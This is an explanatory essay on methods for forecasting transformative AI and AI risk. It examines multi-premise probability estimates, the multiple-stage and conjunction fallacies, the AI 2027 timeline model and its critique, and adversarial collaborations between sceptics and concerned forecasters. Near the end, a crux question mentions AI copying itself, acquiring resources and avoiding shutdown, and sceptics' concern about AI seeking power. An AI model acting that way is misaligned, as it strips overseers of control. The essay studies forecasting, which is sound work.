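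The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. Carlsmith did not move far towards their views, partly because the written arguments in their reviews were not very persuasive, and partly because the sixth premise is largely a question of ethics, on which a good forecasting record counts for less.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

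Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used the same method to argue that a forecast was far too high. They made the argument in an Open Philanthropy contest on whether AGI would arrive by 2043. The judges' probabilities ranged from about 10% to 45%, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated 0.4%.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" counts AI as transformative AGI only if it can do nearly all valuable work, including manual work, for $25 an hour or less, and is already in use on a large scale by 2043. An AI as intelligent as a person but too expensive to replace most workers would not count. This definition is stricter than Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, which an AI without a robot body could meet by speeding up science.

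| Step, given the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
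| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Economic depressions do not | 95% |

The estimate for running costs, the lowest of the ten, starts from how much computation the human brain does. Earlier estimates put this at about 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second, counting roughly one operation each time a synapse fires. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied this by about a thousand because real neurons are more complex than artificial ones, and by another hundred because neurons also compute when they don't fire. At 2023 prices, an AI that needed that much computation would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour, so costs would have to fall about 100,000-fold. They expected chips to become at most about a hundred times more cost-effective in fifteen years. The rest of the reduction would have to come from AI that needs much less computation than a brain.

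Several of the ten steps look more likely now than they did in 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought something fundamental was missing from AI's algorithms, partly because decades of work had not produced a reliable self-driving car. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and the time horizon that METR measures has grown many times over. No AI can yet do nearly all human work, but their 60% estimate for the first step now seems low.

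They doubted the second step because people learn most skills by trying, seeing the result and trying again, which takes decades. They pointed out that an AI chef cannot bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a person can. They also considered that many copies of an AI might get around this limit by practising in parallel and pooling what they learn. Since 2024, AI companies have had great success with a version of this, in which a model makes many attempts at mathematics and programming problems at once. The method works best where a computer can check the answer quickly, so its success is weaker evidence about cooking or managing people.

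An hourly budget of $250,000 would have rented about 100,000 of the leading chips of 2023. Nobody uses close to that many to run one copy of a model, yet models already complete programming tasks that take skilled people hours or days. At least for that kind of work, AI needs far less computation than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think the brain performs. It may need more for the jobs it can't do yet.

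Chip production has also grown faster than they expected. They described growth of 50% a year in Nvidia's data-centre sales as "blistering". Those sales were about $16 billion a year in early 2023 and reached about $115 billion in the company's financial year to January 2025. Higher prices account for some of the increase, so the number of chips grew less. Robots have advanced less. Companies sell humanoids that walk well, but none that can do most manual jobs.

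No war, pandemic, depression or regulation has derailed AI since 2023, but that is only weak evidence about the last five steps. Their combined probability was 38%. If the risk of derailment were spread evenly over the years to 2043, reaching the end of 2026 without one would raise that probability to about 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the risks of war and regulation to be highest once AGI was close. If they are right, the past three years are even weaker evidence.

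Suppose someone gives the first three steps 80%, 75% and 50%, leaves robots at 60%, raises chips and electricity to 70%, and gives the last five steps a combined 45%. Multiplying these gives about 6%, which is about fourteen times the original estimate but still below the judges' range.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Their steps average about 58%. The average would have to be 79% for the product to reach 10%, and 93% for it to reach even odds.

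The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the misuse of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman (2016) quotes the definition in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a reply to Yudkowsky. It consists of three mistakes:

- People multiply the probability of each stage considered alone, when they should assume that all the earlier stages have happened.
- They avoid very high probabilities, so each added stage lowers the total.
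- They leave out other routes to the conclusion.

Yudkowsky's example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave Trump about a 2% chance of getting through them all. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver was still imagining a weak candidate at the later stages, when a Trump who had won the early stages would have been stronger.

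A small example shows how much the first two mistakes matter. Suppose an AI must be able to write software, design experiments and interpret results to carry out a research project by 2032. Someone thinks there is an even chance that present training methods will keep working. If they do, each ability has a 90% chance of arriving in time, independently of the others. If they don't, each has a 10% chance. Each ability on its own therefore has a 50% chance.

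The abilities are correlated because they all depend on the same training methods. Once the first has arrived, the methods are probably working, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. Once the second has arrived too, the chance of the third is 89%.

| How the person calculates | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Each ability considered alone | 50% × 50% × 50% | 12.5% |
| Each ability given the earlier ones | 50% × 82% × 89% | 36.5% |
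| The last two abilities each split in half | 50% × 90.6% × 90.6% × 94.3% × 94.3% | 36.5% |
| The same split, but the person never goes above 80% | 50% × 80% × 80% × 80% × 80% | 20.5% |

The person holds the same beliefs about training methods in every row. Splitting a step does no harm if they then give the parts higher probabilities, as in the third row, but many people would feel overconfident writing down 94%.

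Nate Soares criticises Carlsmith's approach in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He says that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, the overall probability drifts towards 1 in 2^n, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. He put the probability of catastrophe at 77% using a three-premise version of the argument, and at 69% using all six premises. He also thinks that if someone's first few surprising predictions come true, their method was probably sound, and their later predictions deserve much more trust.

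Other forecasters noticed a similar gap. Garfinkel would have guessed a couple of per cent, but got 0.4% by multiplying the individual answers. Kokotajlo gave a total well above the product of the individual answers, partly because of this fallacy. The superforecasters gave a total of 1%, while their medians multiply to 0.2%. Some of that gap could be arithmetic, because the product of several medians generally differs from the median of everyone's products. A forecaster should therefore estimate the total directly as well, and treat a large gap as a sign of a mistake in one of the two figures, though these examples don't show which is more accurate.

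Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that they avoided these mistakes. They assume much faster construction of chip factories and power plants than they would otherwise expect, because demand for them would be very high in a world close to AGI. They also point out that conditioning can lower a probability. For example, a government that sees a rival about to build AGI may be more likely to start a war.

Their estimate for running costs is harder to defend. If the first two steps succeed, researchers have invented the algorithms and found a fast way to train them. To do that, they must have run a great many experiments, which they could afford only if the algorithms were fairly cheap to run. So the success of the first two steps is evidence for the third. The summary of their forecast bases the 16% on the brain and on trends in chips, without adjusting for this evidence. Kaufman did make such an adjustment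 when estimating the chance that future doctors could revive a frozen brain by simulating it on a computer. Kaufman gave little weight to the cost of the simulation, because a world able to scan a brain in such detail would almost certainly have cheap computers.

Yudkowsky called Kaufman's estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that its probabilities were conditional, as a footnote explained, and that the other routes to revival were too unlikely to matter. He accepts that such estimates deserve less trust because it is hard to imagine fully how different the world would look after several surprising steps. But people who don't list the steps tend to forget how many things can go wrong.

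Carlsmith replied to Soares that some claims really do require many things to happen. If someone predicts, for example, that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, multiplying small probabilities is the right response. If one cause makes several premises true or false together, Carlsmith recommends making that cause a premise. In the research example, the first premise would then be that present training methods keep working.

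Soares also objected that Carlsmith listed conditions for catastrophe and treated survival as the failure of any one of them, when he could as easily have listed conditions for survival. As an illustration, Soares listed at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. At 50%, 75% and 60%, these give humanity a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions, so Soares's pessimistic argument contains the third mistake Yudkowsky described. Forecasters can check for this mistake by writing out both lists. If their probabilities of catastrophe and survival add up to much less than 100%, at least one list is missing some routes to its outcome.

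Listing routes can also push a probability too high, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Suppose someone names ten ways in which AI could transform the economy and gives each a 10% chance. If the ten are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 65%. If they are really two independent ways described in different words, the chance is only 19%.

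### Stories that seem more probable than their parts

People who read a forecast as a story tend to make the opposite mistake. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations, and their average was about 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations, and their average was about 0.47%.

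An invasion followed by a suspension of diplomatic relations cannot be more probable than a suspension alone, because every case of the first is also a case of the second. Judging the sequence more probable is the conjunction fallacy, which Fallacy Files' *Probabilistic Fallacy* lists among the arguments that break the laws of probability. The invasion gives a reason for the suspension, which makes the sequence easier to imagine. A detailed account of an AI company automating its research, stealing a lead and winning a contract can have the same effect on a reader.

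A simple safeguard is to estimate the probability of the least likely event in the story, because the whole story cannot be more probable than that event. If a reader gives a scenario a 40% chance but one of its events only 15%, the two estimates are inconsistent. The reader could lower the first, raise the second, or remove the event from the list of premises if the conclusion doesn't need it.

### Does decomposition improve accuracy?

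Most of the experiments on people have tested how they estimate quantities. In 1975 the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues reported that people estimated unfamiliar quantities better when they worked them out from smaller parts. Later work by Donald MacGregor and Armstrong found that this helped mainly with extreme and very uncertain quantities. It is risky to assume that the same holds for probabilities. When people multiply quantities, they may guess one too high and another too low, so the errors partly cancel. The errors don't cancel if someone is reluctant to give any probability above 80%, because they are all in the same direction.

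*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviews the largest body of evidence on forecasting world events, which comes from a project that competed in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. About an hour of training made the project's forecasters roughly 10% more accurate, but the training taught several techniques together, so this result doesn't show how much breaking a forecast into parts helps. Kaufman mentions that businesses routinely predict sales by estimating how many customers will complete each stage of a purchase, and he says this works much better than guessing the final figure. Those businesses can measure each stage on thousands of customers, but nobody has such data on the arrival of AGI.

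*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber et al., October 2026) tests on language models whether forecasters can choose the right premises in advance. A crux is a question whose answer would considerably change a forecast. The researchers had a model forecast the same event repeatedly, then looked for cruxes among the factual questions on which its forecasts disagreed. They also asked a model to predict these questions without seeing the forecasts.

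The events included 59 college basketball games, with nine forecasts of each. For every game, the researchers pooled up to 25 predicted cruxes with up to 25 from the actual forecasts and grouped those that were essentially the same question. Only 13% of the groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes, compared with 39% when the researchers shuffled those two labels at random. For 15 events from Metaculus, the figures were 40% and 71%. In one game, the model predicted that free throws would be decisive, but its forecasts differed over how many times one team had made an earlier opponent lose the ball.

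The predicted cruxes also did worse than chance with three other families of models, and again when the researchers asked for more specific cruxes. But the models that made the predictions were mostly small, and for the Metaculus events they did not see the search results used in the forecasts. The study also counted every crux equally, however much it mattered, and did not test whether knowing the cruxes makes a forecast more accurate. It does not show that people are as bad at predicting cruxes as language models are.

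When Reber and colleagues compared forecasts in pairs, they found many cruxes that reading a single finished forecast missed, though reading one still worked better than predicting the cruxes in advance. People can make the same comparison with little effort if several of them forecast an event separately, write down their reasons, and add any question on which those reasons conflict to the list of premises.

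## Which premises carry the most weight?

Some premises affect a forecast much more than others. An analyst can spend a month refining an estimate that barely changes the forecast, while a quick guess about another premise determines it. Analysts can look for the most important premises with sensitivity analysis, which means changing one input at a time and recording how much the forecast changes. They can also ask people who disagree which facts would change their minds.

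Sensitivity analysis is easy when the forecast is a product of probabilities, because doubling any one of them doubles the product. The premise that matters most is therefore the one with the largest ratio between its highest and lowest plausible values. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 16% chance that running costs would fall far enough and a 95% chance that no economic depression would get in the way. If a reader finds anything from 8% to 80% plausible for running costs and anything from 90% to 99% plausible for depressions, the first range changes the final probability tenfold and the second changes it by 10%. Studying the cost of computing would then be more useful to that reader than studying the risk of a depression.

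Models that forecast dates are harder to test because the effect of one input can depend on the others. The model behind *AI 2027* is a good example because its code is public and a critic has analyzed it in detail.

### The model behind *AI 2027*

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". Such an AI can do every coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company can also run 30 copies of it for each human research engineer using 5% of the company's computing power. This is a stricter standard than the automated coder in the group's later forecasts.

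They used two methods. One extends METR's time-horizon trend until AI can handle tasks long enough to cover all of the company's coding. These were the main inputs, in work time, where a year is 2,000 hours:

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in early 2025, at 80% success | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years | 1.5 months |
| Time the next doubling takes | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
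| Chance that every doubling takes equally long | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that each takes 10% more | 10% | 10% |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 4 months |

Lifland thought an AI able to do six months of real work could probably automate coding. The figure in the table is ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people who set the human times were often new to the code. Lifland's 80% range for this input ran from one month to 1,200 years.

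The simulation draws a value for most of the inputs from a range like this one, calculates a date, and repeats this thousands of times. It also assumes that AI speeds up AI research along the way. Lifland estimates that better algorithms would arrive 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed, and that part of this speedup would come earlier, so the remaining doublings would take less calendar time.

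The other method, which Lifland trusted more, starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that people get up to eight hours to complete. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would match the best human scores, then added time for what RE-Bench leaves out. The table gives median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace, from Lifland and from professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch.

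| What AI must still learn to do | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Complete month-long tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
| Handle very large codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Work without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 18.3 |
| Manage several interacting projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Do the specialised work of AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Become fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 14.7 |

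The columns add up to about 43 and 75 months. The forecasters disagree most, by about a year, about how hard it will be for AI to work from a vague description with nothing to check its answers against. They also disagree by nine months about problems nobody has named, and no experiment can settle that directly.

In April 2025, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027 with the time-horizon method and December 2028 with the RE-Bench method. FutureSearch's median with the RE-Bench method was 2032.

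### How the shape of the curve decides the date

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist titotal, is the most detailed criticism of the model. It mainly criticizes the curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Such a curve is superexponential, meaning it grows faster than an exponential curve.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05 and the one after that about 3.6. The time for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

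total time = first doubling time × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, and the total approaches the first doubling time divided by 0.1, which is 45 months. So the curve reaches every horizon, even a trillion years, in under 45 months.

To grow from 15 minutes to a work-month of 167 hours, the horizon must increase 668-fold, or double about 9.4 times. This takes about 42 months if every doubling takes 4.5 months, and about 28 months if the first takes 4.5 months and each one after is 10% shorter than the last. The next table starts from this baseline and changes one input at a time, leaving out any speedup from AI research and the extra time for cost and speed.

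| Change to the baseline | Months, if doublings stay equal | Months, if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 28 |
| The target is ten work-years | 73 | 37 |
| The first doubling takes 2.5 months | 23 | 16 |
| The first doubling takes 9 months | 84 | 57 |
| The starting horizon is 15 nanoseconds | 203 | 45 |

The first doubling time matters a great deal in both columns. The target matters much less on the superexponential curve, where making it 120 times longer adds only nine months, compared with 31 months if every doubling takes the same time. Lifland and Jurkovic chose very different targets, but the difference hardly affects the date on the superexponential curve.

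The last row comes from a Reddit user's test, reported by titotal. The user ran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter than the real one. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. An AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would be useless, so the prediction that it would become a superhuman coder within about a year comes from the curve.

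Lifland and Jurkovic answer that the two inputs are not independent, so someone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also give the superexponential curve a lower probability. That is a fair reply to the nanosecond test, but it means the 10% figure is a guess about what happens beyond 15 minutes and has no support from progress at shorter horizons.

The guess about how doubling times change has a large effect. Reaching a target of ten work-years takes 51 months if each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, 37 months if it is 10% shorter, and 22 months if it is 20% shorter. If each doubling is 10% longer, it takes 168 months (14 years). The April model made each doubling 10% shorter in every superexponential run, so its range of dates left out this uncertainty.

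Lifland and Jurkovic expected the doublings to get shorter partly because people seem to need less new skill to go from one-month to two-month projects than from one-day to two-day projects. Under the 10% rule, AI would take about 63% as long to make the first jump as the second. titotal doubts that this holds for language models, because they learn from examples, and the internet has far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. Lifland and Jurkovic also noted that the horizon had recently been doubling every 3.5 months, compared with every seven months over the longer period. The 3.5-month estimate used only a few models, and the faster pace could have been a one-time gain from training AI to act as an agent.

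They also withdrew their argument that shorter release delays make the superexponential curve more likely. Companies used to wait months before releasing a finished model and now wait less. But if older models existed long before their release, real progress has been slower than the release dates suggest, so the shorter delays count slightly against a recent acceleration.

The curve also gives results that are hard to explain when it is extended far enough. It has AI progressing from tasks that take a thousand work-years to tasks that take ten thousand in about five weeks, too little time for computing power or training data to change much. Most runs of the simulation don't get that far because they stop using the curve once AI reaches the target.

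### How well did the model fit the past?

One way to check a forecasting model is to run it backwards and compare the result with what happened. When titotal did this, the model implied that AI progress in early 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022 because AI was helping with the research. Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped up progress in algorithms by only 3–30%.

In a test using Jurkovic's median inputs, the curves also fitted METR's past measurements poorly. The superexponential curve was far off. The curve labelled exponential was closer, but it also bent upwards because the simulation added the research speedup to every curve. titotal assumed that the full range of simulations, which this test did not cover, would contain most of the real data, but thought the data should not lie at the edge of a model's range.

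The RE-Bench method depended less on data than it seemed to. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, and it reached the level of the best humans in 2026. But the simulation never used this curve and instead drew the date from ranges the forecasters had chosen themselves: September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland, and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. Lifland told titotal that the fitted curve had informed these estimates. The fit itself assumed that scores would level off at around 2.0, well above the 1.5 that stood for the best humans, and with a ceiling of 1.4 the curve would never reach 1.5.

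Even a good fit to the data would not have settled which forecast was right. titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. The curves fit almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The critique then lists six curves that someone could defend with a plausible reason for ignoring some of the points, along with the dates when each would reach the two forecasters' targets.

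| Assumption about future progress | Jurkovic's target | Lifland's target |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| Each is 10% shorter, and AI speeds up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The faster trend of 2024–2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gradually | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at a horizon of ten hours | never | never |

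titotal endorsed none of the six. With so few data points, the choice among them has to rest on an argument about how AI improves, and a reader who wants to check the forecast should begin with that argument.

### What the authors conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They accepted that a widely shared graph, which supporters had presented as *AI 2027*'s prediction, had not come from the model. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. At first they did not expect the criticism to change their median date much, though Lifland later thought it might.

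They also defended publishing an imperfect model, arguing that it showed others what their forecast rested on and that nobody had a better one. Lifland agreed that the model's many adjustable inputs were a reason to distrust the result. A disclaimer added in December 2025 describes the forecast as relying substantially on intuitive judgment, which they consider unavoidable with so little evidence.

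Their strongest defence was that the RE-Bench method depends less on the disputed curve. It uses the curve only for the growth in AI's time horizon from a few hours, when AI matches the best RE-Bench scores, to a few weeks. titotal agrees that the probability of superexponential growth has little effect over such a short range, but objects that the method replaces the curve with guesses about AI systems that don't exist yet.

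Later corrections suggest that another premise mattered at least as much as the curve, namely how much AI speeds up AI research before it can do all the coding. In titotal's comparison of Lifland's RE-Bench simulations, the median date was four years later without this speedup. In May 2025 Lifland changed the model to better account for diminishing returns, where each improvement in software takes more research than the last. This moved the median by 13 months in the time-horizon method and eight in the RE-Bench method, more than any other change in that update. Letting the superexponential growth begin later moved the time-horizon median by five months in the same direction and the RE-Bench median by one month in the opposite direction.

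The same part of the model contained a programming error. Suppose AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.1 now and 8.5 once there is a superhuman coder. Halfway to that point, the intended factor was 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. According to Lifland and Jurkovic's page, the error shifted the median date by about nine months. Someone who examined only the shape of the curve would have missed it.

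### What changed in the AI Futures Model

The model that replaced this one in December 2025 also begins with METR's time horizon. It ties the horizon to effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. Growth in effective compute depends on the company's chips, its researchers and the help they get from AI.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the future into three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, so an AI company can set up experiments faster. But experiments need computing power, and once that runs short, more coding helps less and less. In the second, AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher. The third covers what happens once AI does all the research.

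With median inputs, the new model puts the arrival of a superhuman coder about five years later than the old time-horizon method did with its superexponential curve. About two of those years come from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. About one year each comes from including the computing power that experiments need, expecting slower growth in chips and staff, and changing other inputs, mostly those governing the time horizon. The forecasters say that such changes to the model altered their views more than new evidence about AI did. A sensitivity analysis that varies only the numbers can therefore miss some of the most important premises, because they are built into the equations.

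Of the numerical premises, how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon becomes still has the largest reported effect. Kokotajlo's settings gave a date of 2029 for an automated coder. Changing only the trend to exponential moved that date to 2034. A reader who made the same change to the default settings on the project's website got 2042.

Kokotajlo then kept the exponential trend but used the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, which brought the date forward to 2030. So the superexponential assumption changes the date by five years or by one, depending on the doubling time. Kokotajlo also questioned whether the other inputs should stay fixed. Someone who thinks horizons grow exponentially may interpret them differently and may then want a different target for an automated coder. Changing one input at a time is a good start, but inputs that depend on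 each other have to change together.

The forecasters' theoretical case for a superexponential trend is that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so its time horizon must become infinite at some date. But METR's horizon depends on how often AI succeeds, not on how it compares with people. An AI could beat people at every length and still fail more often on longer tasks, as people do. Its success rate would then fall below 80% at some length, and its horizon would be finite. Lifland and Jurkovic made this objection themselves in a footnote to the earlier model. Even if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, that does not show when growth will start to accelerate or by how much.

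The group later shifted towards estimating how much AI speeds up programmers. This makes the forecast depend less on the shape of the horizon curve, but the forecasters must judge how large a speedup counts as full automation.

### Which facts would change someone's mind?

Sensitivity analysis shows how far a forecast would move if an input were different, but not how likely the input is to be different or whether anyone can find out. The value of information includes that likelihood, because it measures how much, on average, a person expects their forecast to change when they learn the answer to a question.

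For a yes-or-no question, a simple version is:

average change = 2 × c × (1 − c) × d

Here c is the probability of a yes, and d is the difference between the person's forecast after a yes and after a no. Sensitivity analysis measures d. The rest of the formula is largest when c is 50% and close to zero when the person is almost sure of the answer.

Suppose someone is 99% sure that the laws of physics allow AGI. They give AGI a 30% chance by 2035 if the laws allow it and no chance if they don't. Learning whether the laws allow it would change their forecast by only 0.6 percentage points on average. Suppose they also think a new training method has an even chance of working, and that AGI by 2035 is 35% likely if it works and 25% likely if it doesn't. Learning whether it works would change their forecast by five points. The training method is therefore more worth investigating, even though the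 premise about physics matters more to the argument because AGI is impossible without it.

A dramatic event can have no value of information. Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, the code and data for the study described below, gives the example of a forecaster with a 3% credence in AI doom who thinks there is a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. If their credence in doom would be 3% with or without the attack, they would learn nothing about doom from finding out whether it happened.

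A question can be informative to two people who disagree without reducing the expected gap between their forecasts. Suppose a concerned forecaster gives a catastrophe a 25% chance and a sceptic gives it 1%. Both think a certain test has an even chance of finding dangerous behaviour. If it does, the concerned forecaster will move to 32% and the sceptic to 1.5%. If it doesn't, they will move to 18% and 0.5%. The gap between them will be either 30.5 or 17.5 points, which averages 24, the same as it is now.

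If two people assign the same probabilities to the possible answers to a question, and each updates consistently, they cannot expect the answer to narrow the gap between their forecasts on average. They can expect that only if they disagree about what the answer will be, so that it will surprise at least one of them. Two people looking for a crux should therefore start with events whose probabilities they disagree about most.

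### Sceptics and concerned forecasters

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such questions about AI risk through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned experts.

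Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. They also looked for questions whose answers would change their estimates the most, mostly questions that could be answered by 2030.

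The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments were not always the reason for the fall, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had paid more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain why their estimates stayed so far apart.

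One of the best questions for narrowing the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would shift their views. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress produced no such ability. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of participants, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

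That effect is small, but individual participants did find some questions informative. For at least half of each group, one or more questions were at least 5–10% as informative as an oracle that could reveal whether the catastrophe would happen. The report gives an example of a question this informative for a concerned person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. They think there is a 20% chance that the answer will be yes. A yes would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. By the formula above, the average change is 7.5 percentage points.

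The concerned participants' best questions were about alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI actually seeking power in harmful ways. An answer that changed one group's views would often not have changed the other's. AI's effects on the economy over the next few years and progress in many AI abilities were weak cruxes, although people often argue about both.

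The arrival of powerful AI is an essential premise but a poor crux, because sceptics and concerned participants both thought it likely. The study defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. A catastrophe caused by AI is much harder to imagine without it. But the median sceptic gave its arrival a 90% chance by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. The groups disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

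The two groups disagreed partly about timing. The concerned group gave a median 40% chance that one of a wider set of bad outcomes, including a large fall in population or well-being, would happen within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. The sceptics spread that risk across the centuries, while the concerned group put most of it before 2100. Test results from the 2020s could not provide much evidence about which group is right.

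Some of the disagreement also came from general views about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinctions that often followed when a more intelligent species, such as humans, reached a new continent. The concerned group also gave more weight to arguments with many steps. Participants on both sides said they would learn a lot from seeing whether people they trusted changed their minds. Such a change might well indicate important new evidence, but participants would not learn from it what the evidence was.

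The study leaves open whether better cruxes exist. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* points out that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would narrow the gap much, because otherwise they would already disagree less. It also notes that the study did not measure how the questions were related. Several answers pointing the same way might change people's views more than any one answer would, or might only repeat the same information.

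### Would faster research change the world?

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a later pilot study, in which METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters. The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

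The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The organisers then asked for new forecasts assuming AI had achieved certain results. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' only to 20.5%, which narrowed the gap from 12 points to 2.5.

Although RE-Bench is relevant to AI research, AI exceeding human performance on it would have changed forecasts little, because many participants already expected that to happen by 2027. If a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters would have considered the acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would have remained much more doubtful.

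METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration, but this is true only if AI succeeds. Suppose the medians were the views of two people who both gave AI a 20% chance of success. If AI failed, the expert would have to move to about 19.9% and the superforecaster to 5.5% to be consistent. The gap would then be 14.4 points, slightly wider than before. A month-long research project is still a good test to watch, because a success would bring the two close together.

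Assuming faster AI progress did not resolve the disagreement between experts and superforecasters about what happens to society. They forecast four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The median expert gave each event a probability above 18%, and the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume that progress had become three or even ten times as fast, but the gap remained. The sample was small, and answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily have been different with other participants.

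Judging by their explanations, the participants seem not to have all imagined the same future. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters were split on whether it meant AGI. They also doubted that AGI would have such large effects, citing physical and technical limits and human intervention. A follow-up survey could explicitly ask both groups to assume that AGI exists. If their forecasts then moved closer together, part of the original gap came from interpreting the question differently.

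## When does a trend line support a forecast?

Many forecasts of transformative AI start from a trend line. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months for six years, so it seems natural to expect another doubling in the next seven months. *AI 2027* and titotal disagreed about how that line should curve, but the first question is whether to extend it at all.

An extrapolation supports a forecast if four premises are true:

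1. The measure is sound, so a rise on the chart is a real rise in what the chart claims to measure.
2. The measure tracks whatever the forecast is about.
3. The curve has the right shape.
4. The causes of the past growth will last until the forecast date.

Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only 41% confident that all four are true. METR's chart is worth examining because METR publishes its data and critics have reanalysed it.

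### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with instructions clear enough for a program to score the result. To time a task, METR pays skilled professionals to do it as fast as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says these professionals have about five years of experience on average. Some tasks have no reliable human times, so METR uses an expert's estimate.

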